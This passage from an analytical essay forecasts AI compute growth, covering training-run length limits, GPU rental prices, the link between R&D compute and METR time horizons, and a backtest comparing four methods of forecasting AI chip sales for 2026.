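If both runs last 90 days at 40% utilization, each uses about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer had kept its original shares and trained for 1.4 times as long, the second run would have been 4.2 times as large as the first. The same growth in the world's chips could lead to either result.

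In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, although OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI points out that earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. It expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, because a developer whose total compute has grown faster than its training runs has plenty of room for a larger one. The size of the largest run is therefore hard to forecast, since it can jump without any new construction.

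### How long a run can last

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 models, that frontier language model runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020. This growth can't continue for long, because a very long run ties a developer to old chips and methods.

The limit follows from a simple trade-off. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* delivers useful compute in proportion to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold:

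*L* = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months

Runs will reach this length around May 2027 if the trend continues, although the 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. If it had been growing fivefold a year and runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

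Faster research shortens the limit on training runs. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run would be 5.7 months. A developer that discovers better methods every few weeks has good reason to train a moderately sized model, release it and start again, which fits what Anthropic says about its 2026 models.

Developers also choose when to start training runs. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov mentions a large pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 as a voluntary step towards slowing AI development. Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Forecasters could not have predicted this delay from shortages of memory or transformers.

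### The rise in GPU rental prices

The hourly rental price of a GPU is the price of compute itself, so it might seem a better signal than any component's price. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices then rose 30% in early 2026.

The timing suggests that demand for using models was the main cause. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI attributes the strong demand to coding and to agents that carry out long tasks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that computation was getting cheaper but usage was growing even faster, and that record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Supply also grew quickly, with the capacity to serve AI agents rising 4.6-fold in a year, according to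 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Final training runs can have accounted for only a small part of Anthropic's new demand for compute. Colossus 1 alone could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days at 40% utilization. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of Colossus 2, which would make no sense if it mainly needed them for final runs of this size. Experiments are harder to rule out as a major source of the demand, because they use the same chips and the rental price doesn't show how customers use them.

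A higher rental price can even make training runs smaller for a while, because chips used for training can't serve customers, and the lost revenue is larger when compute is scarce. The effect may reverse later, as revenue from customers pays for more chips. Anthropic limits the short-term effect by reserving a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when customers get worse service as a result, according to an interview with its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

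### From compute to capability dates

People often want to know the size of future training runs so they can predict when AI will be able to do certain things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) connects the two using time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the tasks take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

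In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while this gives

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiments and training each take a constant share of R&D compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute.

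If growth in R&D compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale halves. The time horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven, and a milestone six doublings away takes seven years to reach instead of three and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because models reach 80% reliability later than 50%, so more of the remaining progress would come after the slowdown.

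The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the relation between compute and time horizon fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

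The model also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits research. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware.

### The case for algorithms

Recent evidence seems to point away from compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a measure called pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

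| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet o1 and o3 scored higher because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The acceleration came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models.

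Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the table doesn't prove that compute was unimportant. McCandlish's statement is stronger evidence because the 10²⁶ limit includes reinforcement learning compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress.

Developing better algorithms also takes compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on all R&D compute, including compute used for experiments. Small final runs therefore fit the model as long as the compute used for the experiments behind them kept growing.

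METR estimated in November 2026 that AI itself caused about 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this overstates AI's contribution. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labor, a sensible developer also doubles its compute for experiments to test the extra ideas. Progress then doubles, with a factor of 1.46 from labor and 1.37 from compute. By this accounting, AI's direct contribution falls from 80% of the speed-up to about 44%.

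The argument assumes that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant cost. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says AI would deserve the full 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The 30% increase in rental prices was much smaller, although it may understate the cost of taking chips from customers.

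Automation weakens the other assumption, that labor isn't a limit. IT之家 reports that, by Anthropic's measurements, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude itself judged how automated each task was. More AI labor could speed up research even if compute for experiments grew slowly. But AI systems doing research also need chips, so a chip shortage would limit both the labor and the experiments.

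The two views differ most on what would happen if growth in R&D compute slowed. Recent data can't settle this, because compute has grown and algorithms have improved at the same time. For now, total R&D compute looks like a better input to a capability forecast than the size of the largest run. It is also easier to connect to component supply, because that doesn't require knowing how compute is divided between experiments and final training.

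### How few models have known training compute

There is very little data for testing these claims on recent models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. The sample included important systems but was not complete.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 |
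| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Anyone can download the weights, or learned parameters, of an open-weight system, but not those of a closed one. No closed system from 2026 in the sample had an estimate of training compute. A forecaster could relate compute to time horizons for seven systems, all from before 2026.

The models with missing training compute figures are unlikely to be a random sample, because developers decide what to publish and have become more secretive as competition has grown. If efficient developers such as Anthropic keep their compute totals secret while others let outsiders count their chips, a trend fitted to the known models will overstate how much compute a frontier model needs.

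Costa also found a problem with the time horizons themselves. METR revised its test in 2026, and seven systems have results on both versions. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one (2^1.206). The new version would therefore show faster growth for the same models, though seven systems are too few to measure the difference precisely.

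In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks developers to publish the training compute of every model, which they could do immediately because they already know it. Anthropic's statement gives only an upper limit for most of its models, without naming them, so nobody can add them to a trend line. Exact totals would fill the largest gap in Costa's table. A forecaster who starts from chip supply would also need each developer's R&D share, which none of them publishes regularly.

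## Testing the methods on compute growth in 2025 and 2026

The test below uses AI chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates every quarter, because developers disclose too little about their training runs to test forecasting methods on those. It compares four forecasts of sales growth, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), that someone might have made in January 2026.

### Four forecasts and one outcome

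Epoch AI released its chip sales database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI published its growth estimate of 3.3-fold a year the next day. The January 28 version of the sales table has complete figures up to September 2025, so the forecast date is the end of January.

The test uses as its outcome Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives this rate as 0.40 orders of magnitude a year (10^0.40 ≈ 2.51).

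- **Published trend.** Sales keep growing 3.3-fold a year.
- **Latest year's growth.** Sales grow as fast as they did in 2025, which was 2.7-fold. Epoch AI published that figure only in May 2026. The January table gives 9.7 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2025 and 3.4 million for the same quarters of 2024, or 2.8-fold growth.
- **Spending times price-performance.** Cloud companies' capex grows 70% and a dollar buys 30% more computing power, so sales grow 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2-fold. These inputs come from Epoch AI's May article, although most of the 2025 capex figures were public by January.
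- **HBM supply.** Growth in compute equals growth in HBM output divided by growth in memory per H100e. This version assumes that output repeats its 2025 growth, when the market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, and that prices and memory per H100e stay the same. The forecast is then 1.9-fold. It is an extrapolation of supply, which is weaker than a forecast based on the memory makers' production plans.

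The logarithmic error is log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome). It is the same size for forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor. A forecast of twice the outcome has an error of +0.30 and a forecast of half the outcome has −0.30, while the percentage errors are +100% and −50%.

| Method | Forecast | Error | Logarithmic error | Inputs public in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published trend | 3.3× | +32% | +0.12 | yes |
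| Latest year's growth | 2.7× | +8% | +0.03 | no, but January data gave 2.8× |
| Spending times price-performance | 2.2× | −12% | −0.05 | only in part |
| HBM supply | 1.9× | −22% | −0.11 | yes, given the assumptions |

Repeating the latest year's growth gave the most accurate forecast, but with the 2.8-fold figure available in January, its error would have been 12%, about the same as the spending method's. The published trend was the least accurate because its fit included the 2023 surge.

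### How uncertain the outcome is

Forecasting a repeat of 2.7-fold growth is more accurate than the spending method only if the true rate is above about 2.44, the geometric mean of the two forecasts. If the October estimate is about as uncertain, in relative terms, as the January one, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.1, so either method could be the more accurate one.

Last place is just as uncertain. The HBM method would have been worse than the published trend if the outcome had been above 2.53.

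The forecasts and the outcome also share data. The October trend starts in 2024, so at least seven of its ten or eleven quarters were already in the January table. Sales in those seven quarters were 0.92, 1.12, 1.36, 1.90, 2.72, 3.05 and 3.89 million H100e, and a trend line through them rises 2.7-fold a year. The line through the whole period rises only 2.5-fold a year, so sales after September 2025 must have grown about 2.1- or 2.2-fold a year, unless Epoch AI has revised the older figures substantially.

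A forecaster in January would have been trying to predict this later growth. Compared with an outcome of 2.2, the spending method's forecast is almost exactly right and the HBM method's is 12% too low. Repeating the latest year's growth gives a forecast that is 23% too high, and the published trend gives one that is 50% too high.

Other evidence points to faster growth. Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, although that figure may cover all chips in use rather than new sales. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second.

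In the January table, Google's TPUs added 0.63 million H100e in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.80 million in the third. A year later, the figures were about 1 million and 2 million, so annual growth in TPU sales rose from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold in one quarter. Bogaart and colleagues say the TPU shipments helped overall growth reach 2.5-fold, so a test that ended one quarter earlier might have ranked the methods differently.

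The forecast also depends on the unit of performance. H100e counts 8-bit operations, while Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Spending on AI chips rose 63% in 2025 after inflation, and each dollar bought 91% more performance by Epoch AI's measure, so the total performance sold grew about 3.1-fold. In this unit, a forecast that repeated the latest year's growth would have been almost as high as the one from the published trend.

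### Several trends to choose from

The trend in January 2026 depended on the starting year and on which chips were counted. Starting the trend line in 2024 would have given 2.7-fold growth instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia chips alone, 2.3-fold a year since 2019, would have been 8% too low.

The closest match came from the growth rate of leading AI supercomputers. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that their performance had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip had both grown about 1.6-fold a year. A forecaster who applied the 2.5-fold rate to worldwide chip sales would have been almost exactly right, but had no strong reason to do so, because the largest machines can grow faster than total sales if developers concentrate their chips in fewer places.

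The four trends predicted growth of between 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold, a range nearly as wide as the range across the four methods. An analyst who picked the best trend after seeing the outcome could make extrapolation look far more accurate than it was.

### Changing one input

The spending method's result depends heavily on where its two inputs come from:

| Spending growth | Gain in price-performance | Forecast | Error |
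|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in the test | 30% | 2.2× | −12% |
| 17%, from analysts' January forecasts | 30% | 1.5× | −39% |
| 75%, from the companies' October guidance | 30% | 2.3× | −9% |
| 70% | 45%, the trend since 2023 | 2.5× | −1% |
| 70% | 91%, the gain in 2025 | 3.2× | +30% |

In January, analysts expected the large technology companies to spend about $485 billion in 2026. If that forecast covered the four companies that spent $416 billion in 2025, it implied growth of only 17%, and the spending method would have ranked last using it. The companies raised their plans during the year, so by October the same method gave a much better estimate.

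Replacing the 30% gain in price-performance with a newer estimate moves the method from second place to first. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had risen 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, or 45% without the adjustment. The 45% figure applies here because capex growth isn't adjusted for inflation. But Epoch AI's series runs to the end of 2025, so it could not have published the complete series before the forecast date.

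Annual gains in price-performance varied widely around the average. Price-performance improved only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and using that gain in the spending method would have implied 2.1-fold growth in compute. The method therefore needs a forecast of when the next generation of chips will arrive. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips near the cost of making them, so a shift towards those chips also raises the measured gain.

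HBM forecasts are just as sensitive to the assumed growth in supply. If a forecaster had expected output to grow 40% instead of 94%, the method would have predicted 1.4-fold growth in compute, an error of −44%.

Packaging allows a check with real supply forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that TSMC's CoWoS capacity changes steadily between year-end estimates. On that basis, average capacity in 2025 was about 54,000 wafers a month. The table assumes that computing power per wafer grows 1.4-fold, roughly as it did in 2025:

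| Forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 | Growth in average capacity | Implied growth in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88,000 wafers a month (DIGITIMES, mid-2025) | 1.47× | 2.1× | −18% |
| 90,000–110,000 (*AI Chip Components*) | 1.58× | 2.2× | −12% |
| 120,000–140,000 (TrendForce, 2026) | 1.86× | 2.6× | +4% |

The conversion from wafers to compute worked well once the capacity figure was right. Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly TSMC would expand. The close match in the last row could be partly luck, because the figure for computing power per wafer also came after January and packaging may not have been the binding constraint in 2026.

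### Statistical evidence on component signals

Published studies of chip cycles provide little direct evidence. Neither Liu and Weng nor Tan and Mathews tested whether component prices predict investment in data centers or growth in AI compute.

Epoch AI's data allow a very small test of HBM. The table compares growth in HBM sales with growth in the computing power of AI chips sold one quarter later:

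| Quarter of HBM sales | Growth in HBM sales | Growth in compute sold in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 40% | 22% |
| Q3 2024 | 40% | 40% |
| Q4 2024 | 53% | 43% |
| Q1 2025 | −13% | 12% |
| Q2 2025 | 22% | 28% |

On a logarithmic scale, the two columns have a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. HBM sales and compute sales in the same quarter have a correlation of −0.33. A leading indicator should show this pattern, and the delay fits the roughly eight weeks between packaging and sale.

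Five pairs are far too few to rely on. Unrelated series of this length would show a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time. Without the first quarter of 2025, the correlation falls to 0.55. The drop in HBM sales that quarter came from the end of Chinese stockpiling, which had little to do with the supply of memory for Nvidia's chips elsewhere.

A forecaster at the time could not have used these figures, because Epoch AI estimated the quarterly HBM market afterwards. Epoch AI is also less confident in the figures for single quarters than in the annual totals.

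Export statistics would be available sooner. The United States imports almost all of its high-tech equipment, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), and much of the demand goes to Asia. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based, publishes export figures for the first 20 days of a month before the month ends. A jump in its chip exports could be an early sign of investment in data centers.

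But exports are measured in dollars, and memory prices have risen sharply. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 4.7 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while contract prices were about 5.3 times as high. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that shipments fell by 12%, even though memory makers were selling everything they could produce. Long-term agreements had probably kept the average price customers paid below the quoted contract price. Adjusting Korean exports with the same price index could also underestimate shipments.

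### Combining a trend with an indicator

A forecaster can average the methods instead of choosing one. The geometric mean of the four original forecasts is 2.49-fold growth, within 1% of the October estimate. The close match is partly luck, because two forecasts were too high and two were too low by similar amounts. Against an outcome of 2.2-fold growth, the average would have been 13% too high.

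Averaging offers some protection because the logarithmic error of such an average cannot exceed the average size of the individual errors, which was 0.08 in this test. The average can still be less accurate than the best single method, and nobody knows in advance which method that will be.

With a longer record, a forecaster could give more weight to the more accurate method. Let σ_T be the typical size of the trend's errors, σ_I the typical size of the indicator's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. If neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the trend is

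(σ_I² − ρσ_Tσ_I) ÷ (σ_T² + σ_I² − 2ρσ_Tσ_I)

and the indicator gets the rest.

Suppose the trend predicts 2.5-fold growth with a typical logarithmic error of 0.08, and an indicator predicts 2.0-fold growth with a typical error of 0.12. The best combination depends on how often the two make the same mistakes:

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the trend | Combined forecast | Typical error |
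|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 2.3× | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 2.4× | 0.079 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 2.5× | 0.080 |

An indicator that is less accurate than the trend can still improve the forecast if its errors are largely independent of the trend's. When the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.5, adding the indicator improves the forecast by only about 2%. The indicator adds nothing when the correlation reaches 0.67, the ratio of the trend's error to the indicator's (0.08 ÷ 0.12).

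Component forecasts and trend forecasts probably have correlated errors. Both would have missed a sudden rise in demand such as the one in 2023, and the HBM and spending methods in this test rely partly on past growth. An indicator's errors are more likely to be independent of the trend's if it uses new information, such as a change in TSMC's equipment orders.

Estimating these weights from a handful of forecasts would add error. Until more data are available, it is safer to set them in advance, for example at two-thirds for the trend and one-third for the indicator. A Bayesian model of the kind Aubry and Renou-Maissant tested would be more flexible, moving away from the trend only as the indicator's forecasts prove accurate.

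### A better test

A better test would record forecasts before the outcomes are known. Forecasters could submit them in the middle of February, May, August and November, starting in February 2027. At those times, the cloud companies have usually reported their capex for the previous quarter, but Nvidia has not yet reported its sales. Each forecast would cover the growth in H100e sold over the next quarter and over the next four quarters.

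The organizers would need to save every data series as it stood on the forecast date:

| Series | How often | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales in H100e | quarterly | Epoch AI revises past estimates |
| HBM sales and contract prices | quarterly and yearly | most prices are secret |
| CoWoS capacity | yearly, or when a new estimate appears | TSMC doesn't publish it |
| DRAM contract prices | quarterly | PCs and phones also affect them |
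| Capex and guidance | quarterly | companies define capex differently |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | quarterly | higher prices raise them without more chips |

Some of the error in Epoch AI's sales estimates is the same every quarter and cancels out of growth rates. The organizers could handle the rest by scoring each forecast against both the first published estimate and the estimate as it stands a year later, and treating a method as the clear winner only if it wins on both.

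The main score would be each method's average absolute logarithmic error, compared with that of a trend line fitted to the previous eight quarters. Fixing the eight-quarter window in advance would prevent analysts from choosing the most convenient one afterwards.

A second score should reward warnings of a slowdown. Each method would give a probability that sales will grow less than twofold over the next four quarters. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the slowdown happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a slowdown comes, a forecaster who always gives 10% scores 0.81, while an indicator that gives 60% scores 0.16. If no slowdown comes, they score 0.01 and 0.36. One correct warning therefore makes up for one false alarm, but not quite for two.

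The number of forecasts needed depends on how much an indicator helps. Suppose it reduces the average logarithmic error from 0.10 to 0.08, and the improvement varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

7.84 × (0.05 ÷ 0.02)² = 49 independent forecasts

Collecting 49 forecasts would take more than 12 years if they were quarterly, or 49 years if they were separate annual forecasts. If the indicator instead halved the error to 0.05, eight forecasts would be enough.

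Existing data can't provide that many. Nvidia has 18 complete quarters of sales from April 2022 to September 2026. An analyst who used the first eight to fit a trend could make only seven forecasts of growth over the following four quarters, and most of those would overlap.

Forecasting each chip designer separately would help a little. If the errors for five designers had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, each quarter would provide as much information as 1.7 independent forecasts (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the test would still take more than seven years.

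A historical test could start before the live test begins in February 2027. Epoch AI's Nvidia trend goes back to 2019, and joining that data to the newer sales figures would give about 31 quarters up to September 2026. The longer period includes the memory glut of 2022 and 2023 as well as the current shortage. Analysts could discard indicators that fail badly over this period, then use the live test on the few that remain.
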